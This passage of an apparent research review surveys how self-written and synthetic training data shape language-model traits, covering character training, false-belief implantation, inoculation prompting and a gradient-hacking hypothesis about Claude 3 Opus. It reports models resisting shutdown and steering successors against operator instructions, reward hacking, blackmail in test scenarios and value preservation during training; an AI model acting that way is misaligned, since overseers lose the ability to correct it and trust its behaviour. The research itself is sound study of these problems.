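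The researcher tried versions of the last two cases, once each. One model had stopped changing because its answers had become too alike. When the researcher added answers from the original model to the pool, the judge had different answers to choose between, and the trait began to change again. In another run, gambling had risen almost to the top of the scale. It fell after the researcher replaced the judge with a program that always picked the least risky answers.

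Over 340 rounds, the average of the kept answers missed the model's next level by a mean of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. That is a modest improvement, especially since it requires knowing which answers the judge kept. The rule showed a larger improvement when predicting a run's final level from only the spread, agreement and mix of answers in the first round. It missed by 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

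Most of the movement came in the early rounds. As a model approaches the top of the scale, it chooses the gamble in nearly all its answers, which leaves the judge little variation to select on. The biggest forecast errors came from changes in how well the judge's preferences lined up with the trait. They can line up in one set of answers and not in another, and training keeps changing the answers. For this reason, some runs that differed only in their random seed went in opposite directions, which no forecast based on the first round could have predicted.

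These runs give some support to the prediction that the selecting environment outweighs the agent's own wishes. The gambling model had a strong tendency of its own, and the judge reversed it. But this happened in only one run, and nobody asked the model what it wanted to become.

### Traits that nobody selects on purpose

The same arithmetic applies when a judge pays no attention to the trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version, which turns out to be an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

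change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tended to become more likely. The last term accounts for any change (Δs) in how much of the trait the same answer counts as showing. This term is zero for traits that one can read off the answer, such as flattery, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever model writes it. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which is why spread and agreement appear in the simpler rule.

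The equation implies that a trait can grow without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in rewarded answers. To test this, Soubki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D." The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the suggestion.

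When the user's suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right at least half the time, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the user had often been an easy way to be right, so training strengthened agreement along with correctness. Other runs under the same conditions did not produce such a model, which again shows how much the result can depend on chance.

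The equation closely tracked the growth of this sycophancy. In a second experiment, on features inside a model with 2 billion weights, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes from step to step. But computing ω requires the model from both before and after the step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. The forecasts in *Value Dynamics* needed further assumptions, chiefly that spread and agreement would stay at their first-round levels.

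### What separates decay, maintenance and growth

A simple equation brings most of these results together. Suppose that each cycle starts from a fresh copy of the original model, and that the copy picks up only a fraction k of the difference between its training examples and the original:

next level = original level + k × (current level + push − original level)

The push is spread × agreement, or zero if nobody selects the answers. None of the studies fitted this equation to its data, and real values of k and the push would change from cycle to cycle. The table shows what it predicts for a trait that starts at 0.60, in an original model that has none of it:

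| Cycle | Perfect copying, no push | 90% copying, no push | 90% copying, push of 0.05 | Perfect copying, push of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.00 (the maximum) |

If each generation copies a trait perfectly and selection doesn't favor it, the trait stays at the same level. The bliss models trained on plenty of data came close to this. If copying is imperfect, the trait fades, as it did in the owl chains, although the losses there shrank with each generation. When selection steadily favors an imperfectly copied trait, the trait settles where the gain from selection equals the loss from copying, which is 0.45 in this example. The trait keeps growing only if selection adds more than each cycle loses, and growth stops when every answer shows the trait or the model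 breaks down.

Preference training resembles the last column when each cycle starts from the previous cycle's weights, because the model builds on the trait it already has instead of learning it again. If each cycle restarts from the original model, the preference pairs shift the model toward the trait but don't restore earlier gains, so the trait never gets stronger than one cycle can make it.

The evidence covers about ten traits, most of them deliberately exaggerated, and most of the models had between half a billion and 8 billion weights. Programs did nearly all the scoring. Roe and colleagues say their results may not hold for the largest companies' models, which are much bigger and trained on much more varied data.

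Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of preference cycles that build on one another, and restarting from the original model did stop the growth in their experiments. Restarting might not work as well when a judge selects the answers. A fresh copy trained on the most flattering tenth of its predecessor's answers learns the added flattery from the text, even though it has none of its predecessor's weights. If the copying is good enough, flattery would keep growing according to the equation.

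## Which kinds of self-written data change a model most deeply?

In most of the training loops described so far, the examples showed the trait in action. A model can also write about itself, and a developer who wants a candid chatbot could train it on at least five kinds of text:

| Kind of data | Example for a candid chatbot |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A user shares a weak business plan, and the chatbot points out the flaws |
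| Reflection on its own character | The chatbot writes a long biography of itself that dwells on why it values candour |
| First-person reaction | Asked for its first thought when a friend shows off a bad poem, it answers, "She'd want to know" |
| Plain self-description | "I am a candid assistant" |
| Outside document | An invented news article describes the chatbot's habit of telling users hard truths |

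A change counts as deep here if it appears in roles the training data did not include, withstands pressure, and affects what the model chooses as well as how it talks. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses similar criteria for beliefs. It also examines whether a model represents an implanted claim internally the way it represents things it learned in pretraining.

In Open Character Training, the model being trained wrote much of its own data, but in most of the other experiments a different model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, wrote the text. Those experiments can show which kinds of text change a model, but not whether the effect depends on who wrote it.

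### Adding reflection to demonstration

Open Character Training, the method that Maiya and colleagues developed, has three stages:

1. A person writes the first-person statements about the character, known as its constitution.
2. In distillation, a second model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains it to prefer the in-character answers to its own.
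3. In introspection, the distilled model responds 1,000 times to each of ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 conversations with itself, each ten turns long. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

The third stage produces details that are not in the constitution. One Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles.

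To find out what introspection added, Maiya and colleagues began conversations out of character. The original model answered the first question in its ordinary manner. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model had to continue. A classifier read this second answer and guessed which of the 11 characters it came from. The researchers reported the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the answers it labelled "poetic" came from the poetic model) with recall (how many of the poetic model's answers it recognised):

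F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing among 11 equally common characters would score about 0.09, and perfect recognition would score 1.

| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The distilled models usually returned to character by themselves, and the models with introspection did so more reliably. The full method also did better when users told the models to drop the role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that relied on system prompts were particularly fragile in that test and often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants.

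The comparison doesn't show that reflection deepens a trait more than demonstration does, because the fully trained models had seen 12,000 more examples. Of those, 2,000 were long conversations in character, which are good practice for a test of staying in character. The comparison lacks a control model that received 12,000 further demonstrations instead. Maiya and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data.

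The classifier also measures manner more than substance, and a model could learn a sarcastic tone without changing much else. A second test came closer to measuring choices. The system prompt offered a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which, and a judge inferred the choice from its answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same loving character. This test compared models before and after the whole procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of introspection.

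*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applied character training to decisions about gambles. The trained models became substantially more cautious, and where distillation succeeded, they stayed cautious when the decision was presented differently. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly from money to computing time and more weakly to saving lives. When the researchers removed the list of options, models trained directly on answers to such problems often replied in the format of their training examples and staked the whole budget on the gamble. But character training did not consistently beat direct training on the other tests of transfer, and it worked much less well in Qwen models than in Gemma models. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution.

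### Reactions that imply a belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can acquire more than its training text states. The study is based on a theory from Aaron Beck, whose work underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's account, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what she notices and remembers, how she explains events and whether she tries.

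Wu and colleagues trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on the immediate thoughts alone. GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each model trained on about 343 reactions based on a single one of these six beliefs. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief.

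The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire that clinicians had written. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The models did not write anything. A program calculated how probable each reply was and counted the one with the highest score as the model's choice:

score of a reply = sum of the log probabilities of its tokens / number of tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps short replies from scoring higher just because they are short. The analysis covered only kinds of questions missing from the training data, such as how the model would cope or why something had happened. Before training, models chose the reply expressing a given belief 16.7% of the time (one in six) on average. Training on that belief raised the figure by 14 to 24 percentage points.

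Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift. The shift also depended partly on the specific belief used in training, not only on whether that belief was negative or positive. When a model trained on one negative belief chose a negative reply, it chose the reply matching that belief about half the time, rather than a third. The exception was "unlovable": training on it raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

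One of the checks weakens the result. A reply can score well because it suits the situation or because the model now favours that sort of reply everywhere. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral opening, the shift in one Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others. The training seems to have made the model sound incapable in general more than it changed its responses to particular situations. This may matter little if the aim is to install a disposition.

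#### New roles and new tasks

During training, the system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Without a system prompt, or with one describing a helpful assistant, the models kept 44 to 88% of the shift, so a 20-point shift would shrink to between 9 and 18 points. The shift persisted better than the tenth-generation models' preference for owls, which disappeared from their answers when the prompt was empty.

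Wu and colleagues also predicted which behaviours each belief would change on tasks unlike the training data. They tested these predictions in five sets of trained models, comparing each negative belief with its opposite.

| Behaviour | Belief expected to matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of its own | Worthless | 7 to 15 points less often |
| Answering "I don't know" to factual questions | Incapable | 7 to 16 points more often |
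| Stopping after hearing that an answer was wrong | Incapable | 9 to 14 points more often |
| Expecting bad treatment from others | Unlovable | More often, but only slightly more than with other negative beliefs |

When they could not say "I don't know", the "incapable" models answered about as many questions correctly as the "capable" ones, so they had not lost knowledge. When they could, they said it about three to six times as often on questions that both could answer.

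Other behaviours did not follow the theory. Models' confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems depended on whether the belief was negative, not on which negative belief it was. Conformity did not change. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions of a reward more often, the opposite of the prediction.

Putting the belief in the prompt worked surprisingly well. The best of five prompts shifted the questionnaire choices by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model, and prompts reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The comparison slightly favours the prompts, because some of them described patterns that the questionnaire measures. Still, it suggests that a model's behaviour depends more on the belief than on how the model acquired it, at least while the prompt is in place. Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations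 or contrary evidence, where prompts and training are more likely to have different effects.

#### The same sentences in four formats

The most useful experiment for comparing kinds of data kept the sentences the same and changed only how the training data presented them. In the Llama model, the shift was:

| How the data presented the reactions | Shift on untrained questions |
|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 points |
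| As the reported thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 points |
| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Two other models showed the same order. The thought record was in the first person but had less effect than the report about Sam, so writing "I" isn't what matters most. Producing the reaction as a reply in conversation seems to strengthen the effect, although the formats differed in other ways too. Even the worksheet kept at least half of the effect, so a developer couldn't make the sentences harmless just by labelling them as examples.

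### Self-descriptions that contain no goals

Reactions at least resemble behaviour, whereas *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tests text that only describes what the model is. The paper examines what happens if a model learns that "I" refers to its weights, the process now running, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences.

For each of these five meanings, they fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short questions and answers. Each "weights" model, for example, learned that it is a particular set of trained numbers and ends when no copy of them exists. A second model screened the data to remove any preference, intention, action or value judgement.

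In the test, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things and keep the rest, with no loss of performance. Models rejected a proposal to end whatever they had learned to call "I" more often than the original models did, by these amounts:

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejections, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The running process | 52 |
| The weights | 45 |
| The model family | 27 |
| The preferences | 24 |
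| The goal | 8 |

They did not become more resistant to change in general. Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal concerned something other than "I". The "weights" models also accepted being shut down in 74% of cases when an identical copy would carry on, compared with 47% for the original models. They accepted in only 18% of cases when the replacement was an unrelated model.

When given a choice of how to train a more capable successor, the "family", "goal" and "preferences" models also made it a continuation of themselves 43 to 48% of the time, even though an operator had given instructions for the successor. The original models did so 4% of the time.

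A trait might last longer if the model resists changes to its preferences, but Hao and Ho's results are far from showing this. Every test was a single hypothetical message with labelled options, and no model had tools or control over its own weights. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test whether the self-descriptions survive further training. The data was also not entirely free of values. Its answers explained when the model "ends", and the models probably added a preference for not ending, because human writing is full of people who would rather not end.

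### Documents that describe the world, or the model, from outside

Developers can also put a claim into ordinary-looking articles, textbook passages and reports, then fine-tune a model on them, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they used 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

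They then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had learned plausible claims from documents mostly kept them, and some argued back. Models that got the claim from a system prompt often abandoned it, even though the researchers had picked the most convincing of 20 prompts. In a separate test on another model, longer reasoning had little effect on the implanted beliefs.

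Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more brittle. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that relied on it. A standard probe of model internals classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe could still pick out most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

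A newer method tries to get the same depth from a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about some ten thousand invented facts. Each document began with its fact in a tag, so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. On simple questions about new facts, the model treated the tagged fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When a user expressed doubt and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the fact more readily than models whose weights had been trained on documents about that one fact.

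#### When the belief passes every test and still fails

An article that describes a flattering chatbot as candid is false at first, like the claim about cakes. Training the chatbot on it might make the chatbot candid, or might only make it describe itself as candid. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a case in which training changed a model's description of itself but not its behavior.

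The researchers were studying reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a task's tests. Models that learn to cheat in training can become harmful in other ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with being a bad character. The researchers tried to prevent this association with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view when challenged and approved of its own cheating, so the belief was deep by the usual measures.

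Then they trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. It became more harmful than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores ranged across runs from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

Documents could, however, create a new link. Another set of documents associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. Neither these documents alone nor cheating alone made the model reason that way much more often, but the two together did. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested one model in one training environment, with far less text than pretraining uses, so a larger effort might override old associations too. Their result is still a good reason to distrust any measure of depth that relies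 only on questioning the model, even with hostile questions.

#### Stories about other people

A document can change a model's preferences without mentioning the model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories in which one human character helps another. In one set, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, but they never said so and gave good help with both. When asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, a model trained on these stories picked the spreadsheet 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained on neutral stories and 16% for one trained on stories with the opposite hints. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories.

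The assistant was more likely to pick up habits from story characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters another, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often. The stories contain only humans, so *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection account, in which training examples count as evidence about the Assistant.

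### Is doing better than saying?

Students who completed challenges changed more than those who only accepted them. If models work the same way, demonstrations should change them more than descriptions do, but the most direct comparisons don't agree.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down chances to act unethically. In similar test situations, the model's rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

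Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with chats in which the assistant describes itself, using the same content in both. Documents taught the content better when the test was recall, and the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Wu and colleagues found that a model's own replies had the most effect, but the two studies measured different things. Documents may be better for teaching a model what Claude is like, while replies may be better for getting it to respond that way. The Claude models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so a model can learn a description of its character without fully applying it to itself.

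Training on behaviour can have broader effects than those 10,000 refusals suggest. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The improvement spread beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

There is even less evidence about which kind of data has the longest-lasting effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on as many about AIs behaving badly. They then trained both models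 to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. Afterwards, the models still differed on questions resembling the documents, but they behaved mostly alike in more realistic chats and tasks.

Saying and doing are also harder to tell apart in a model than in a person. A student can say she is outgoing without ever having talked to a stranger. But training a model on the sentence "I am candid" is the same kind of thing as training it on a frank review, because both make certain words more likely. Writing about itself is a form of behaviour for a model, so the 12,000 introspective transcripts in Open Character Training gave the model practice in being the character as well as describing it.

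The evidence therefore doesn't establish a ranking with behaviour at the top and declarations at the bottom. The content of the text and how it was presented explain the results at least as well. Models changed more when they produced the text as their own reply or when it described a character like the assistant, and less when it contradicted something they had already learned. The prediction that enacted behaviour outlasts declared intention remains untested, because none of these studies trained copies of one model on equal amounts of each kind of text and then gave every copy the same unrelated training.

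## Does the reason attached to a behaviour affect what training leaves behind?

Two students may both speak up in every seminar, one because she enjoys the argument and the other because participation counts towards her grade. Self-determination theory predicts that the second is more likely to go quiet when the grading ends. This is hard to test in people because researchers can't give them identical behaviour and different reasons for it. With a language model, researchers can keep the answers in the training data the same, change only the text around them, and see how the model behaves after training.

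An early hint came from models that began to behave maliciously after training on insecure code. When the users in the training examples said they wanted the flawed code for educational purposes, the models did not show this behaviour in the usual tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) argues that the stated purpose protected the model, and turns the idea into a technique.

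### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, a developer trains a model on examples that include an instruction requesting an unwanted trait, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Tan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

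Tan and colleagues used the same method on three datasets that made models broadly malicious, one of which contained nothing worse than odd tastes in music and art. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples sharply reduced malice in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and not that habit.

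A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), published the same idea in the same month, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, on flattery, they trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution that was always right and the answer praised the user. The model then tended to agree with users who were wrong. Stating in the training prompts that the user was correct usually reduced this tendency, but slightly lowered accuracy on that type of problem. The effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

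Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful numbers in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on cruel and manipulative advice preceded by different kinds of prompt, then removed the prompts. Another model scored the answers for malice from 0 to 100.

| Prompts added during training | Malice afterwards, compared with adding no prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (a score of 91.7) |
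| Random sentences | 97% |
| Neutral instructions | 95% |
| Requests for flattery | 66% |
| Requests for malice | 34% (a score of 31.6) |

Inoculation can work better than the last row shows, because Grant and colleagues drew each request for malice at random from a set of three. A single fixed request protected the model almost completely. They found the same for flattery, where the score averaged 94.1 without a prompt, 41.1 with a set of three and 5.6 with single prompts.

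Inoculation is much better at preventing a trait than at removing one. Grant and colleagues also took a model that already had a malice score of 34.3 and trained it further on malicious answers with a single inoculation prompt. Its score fell by only 8.7 points on average.

### Why a request might protect the model

Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for a trait in the prompt makes it less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. This fits the arithmetic of fine-tuning. If a model gives probability p to the next token in a training example, training directly pushes up that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. For example, if asking for Spanish in the prompt raises the probability of an answer's first Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.80, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.20, and the push shrinks in proportion.

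The persona selection account gives a similar explanation in terms of character. In an invented example, a model starts with 95% of its weight on an honest assistant and 5% on a dishonest one, then trains on an answer that cheats on a coding test. Without being asked to cheat, the honest assistant would do so 2% of the time and the dishonest one 60%. If the user asks for the cheat, the honest assistant might comply half the time.

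| Training prompt | Honest assistant | Dishonest assistant | New weight on the dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention cheating | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 | 61% |
| Asks for the cheat | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 | 6% |

The same answer is strong evidence of dishonesty in the first case and almost none in the second.

Several results support this kind of explanation. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one without mentioning the flaws in the code, and it gave no protection. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that drew out more of the trait before training also protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Grant and colleagues measured the training signal inside the model and found that requests for malice brought the push towards malice close to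 zero. But inoculation still worked when they removed that part of the signal, so reducing the push can't be the whole mechanism.

The persona account also implies that forbidding a behaviour and then rewarding it should do more damage than rewarding it without comment, because only a rather dishonest assistant would cheat after being told not to. Fiora Starlight's essay *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* describes an Anthropic experiment that found this. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Telling the model not to cheat made the resulting misbehaviour nearly 50% worse than giving no instruction, while the two prompts that most encouraged cheating reduced it by about 70% or more.

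It may matter that the model is given the reason when it acts. Jose and Stastny used documents to teach a model beforehand that reward hacking was helpful, but this failed to protect it. For comparison, they also wrote permissive training prompts with a similar message, that cheating would help developers find faults in their tests.

### A trait that waits for its cue

Another explanation is that the model learns to behave one way when the added prompt is present and another way when it is absent. Any fixed sentence could then have the same effect, whatever it said. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this by repeating and extending seven earlier experiments. In five of them, irrelevant prompts, such as a remark that honey never spoils, also suppressed some traits. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the trait the developer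 wanted as well as the unwanted one. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but it also restored much of the unwanted one.

They also warn that a prompt describing everything in the training answers leaves the model nothing to learn. The training has then failed, but the result can look like successful inoculation.

Riché and Warncke don't think the earlier findings are wrong. They believe that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the unwanted trait, and that learning to depend on the prompt explains part of the effect, more in some experiments than in others. They mostly used small models and trained each version once, so individual results may be flukes.

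Neutral prompts gave almost no protection in Grant and colleagues' experiments. The system prompt probably explains this apparent contradiction. When the team tested a model under a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of its remaining malice vanished, and scores also fell for some of the models trained with irrelevant prompts. A researcher who changes the system prompt between training and testing may therefore credit inoculation with an effect that comes partly from that change.

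If a trait depends on a cue, it should return when something like the cue does. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculated models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved again when the system prompt resembled the one from training. This happened even with harmless prompts, and with some that meant the opposite of the original. Models trained on insecure code framed as educational had the same weakness, which did not show up in the first study.

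The problem was smaller but remained when the model had written its own training answers or the answers included step-by-step reasoning. This matters for models that train on their own outputs and for companies' reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own answers. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

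### Losing the traits one wants

The second cost of inoculation is that a model may fail to learn what the developer was trying to teach it. Tan and colleagues saw an early sign of this in GPT-4.1, which learned to write in capitals less well when they inoculated it against Spanish. Grant and colleagues measured the loss by writing all their malicious training answers in capitals, a harmless habit that the model should pick up. Capitals made up 99.4% of the letters in the trained model's answers without inoculation and 54.8% with the set of three prompts. Stronger protection blocked the habit.

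In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in the training data. If every example includes a request for the unwanted trait, the wanted trait never appears without that request, so training doesn't teach the model to treat the two traits differently. The researchers found a few clean examples, which showed only the wanted trait, and placed them under a variety of ordinary prompts, while keeping the inoculation prompt on the rest. Clean examples made up only 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training.

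They tried this on six pairs of traits, such as introducing oneself (wanted) and flattery (unwanted). On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation, and in every pair they showed less of the unwanted one under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the clean examples helped by itself, and varying their prompts helped further. Mistakenly treating a flattering answer as clean brought flattery back, but mistakenly inoculating a clean answer did little harm.

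The models could still produce the unwanted trait on request. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants a candid chatbot, since few users will ask to be flattered, but it would be a poor result if the trait were dangerous.

### Can a model supply the reason itself?

In all of these experiments, a researcher wrote the reason. A model that explains its motives as it answers might supply its own, and some people think Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did this. The model often volunteers its reasons for acting. In one conversation about the retirement of old models, it said it was moved by "a genuine love for humanity and desire to do good" and not by ego. In experiments, some models have acted to preserve their existing values during training, and Claude 3 Opus did so more than others.

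Starlight (2026), in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, develops an explanation from a writer known as Janus. It has four steps:

1. The model states a good motive while working out its answer.
2. That statement becomes part of the text it is continuing, so it works like a prompt and makes the rest of the answer more conscientious.
3. If the answer earns a high score, training strengthens the whole sequence, including the statement and whatever inside the model produced it.
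4. The model then states such motives more often, which gives training more of them to strengthen.

"Gradient hacking" usually means that a model deliberately shapes its outputs to steer its own training. Starlight and Janus think that Claude 3 Opus steered its own training mostly as an unplanned side effect of how it talks. One commenter compared this to a model inoculating itself.

The third step draws on the finding that narrow training can shift a model's whole character. For example, training a model on archaic bird names led it to answer like a Victorian. Starlight adds a technical argument. In many networks, a neuron that is inactive while the model writes an answer passes on little or no training signal. Training should therefore change the active parts of the model, such as those behind a sincere motive, more than dormant parts that could have produced the same words for a bad reason.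 The argument is right about dormant neurons, but it assumes that kind words come from kind motives, which is the point in dispute.

#### Objections

Several commenters asked why the loop should strengthen anything. If the model talks about its motives in every answer, good and bad, training will reward the talk in some answers and discourage it in others. In the selection equation that Soubki and colleagues used, a trait that appears equally in every answer has no covariance with reward. The talk can spread through selection only if answers that contain it tend to score higher. Perhaps the program that scored the answers gave higher scores to earnest moral language. In that case the scorer would explain much of the strengthening, and a developer would want to know how Anthropic built it.

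Another commenter noted that training rewards the protest and the action together. A model that agonises over a harmful request, carries it out and gets a high score may learn to agonise and then comply.

There are also simpler explanations. Claude 3 Opus was a large model and may have learned more from the same training. Its good character may also have come first and led to the speeches. Later Claude models may talk this way less because Anthropic disliked some of the accompanying behaviour and trained it out, rather than because the company failed to repeat a lucky accident. Records of what the model wrote during training and how each answer scored could help settle the matter, but they are not public.

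#### The nearest test

In *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, Oliver Daniels (2026) proposed that the speeches came from character training. Anthropic's *Claude character* says Claude 3 was the first model to receive this training. Daniels tested whether it makes a model explain its motives unprompted, a habit he calls motivation clarification.

He trained GPT-4.1 with a version of the distillation stage of Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer in-character answers, and needed only 350 examples. The description of a good character came from that project and includes lines such as "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests". He then put the trained model in a scenario that pressed it to help with harmful requests, and had another model check the trained model's private reasoning for unprompted remarks about its own good motives.

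The trained model made such remarks in every case. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made them nearly as often, and the other models much less. A short course of character training can therefore produce the habit, so it may not be an unexplained quirk of one model. In a follow-up with new questions, the habit appeared mostly in answers about putting humanity's welfare above the model's own wishes, which suggests that a few lines of the description caused it.

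The experiment doesn't show that the remarks deepen a model's values. Daniels points out that character training could produce both the remarks and the deeper values, without either causing the other. His model refused every harmful request, but otherwise it didn't reason much like Claude 3 Opus. Character training can't be the full explanation either, because later Claude models presumably had it too.

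Starlight replied that stated motives help only if they sound sincere to the model itself. Daniels's model had called a request for help with cheating on a test "a moment of extreme moral gravity", and Starlight expects that rewarding such lines would make a model phonier. The distinction is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since anyone can call a stated motive insincere after it fails to help. In the later essay, Starlight suggests measuring sincerity in advance by checking whether a model's internal features for deception respond to the text. Researchers could then test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model on the same actions, one with sincere-sounding motives attached and one without, and comparing how they behave in new situations.

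### Teaching models why

AI companies have begun to supply reasons deliberately, and here the results are clearer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that gave different explanations for the model's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other's to a fondness for America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

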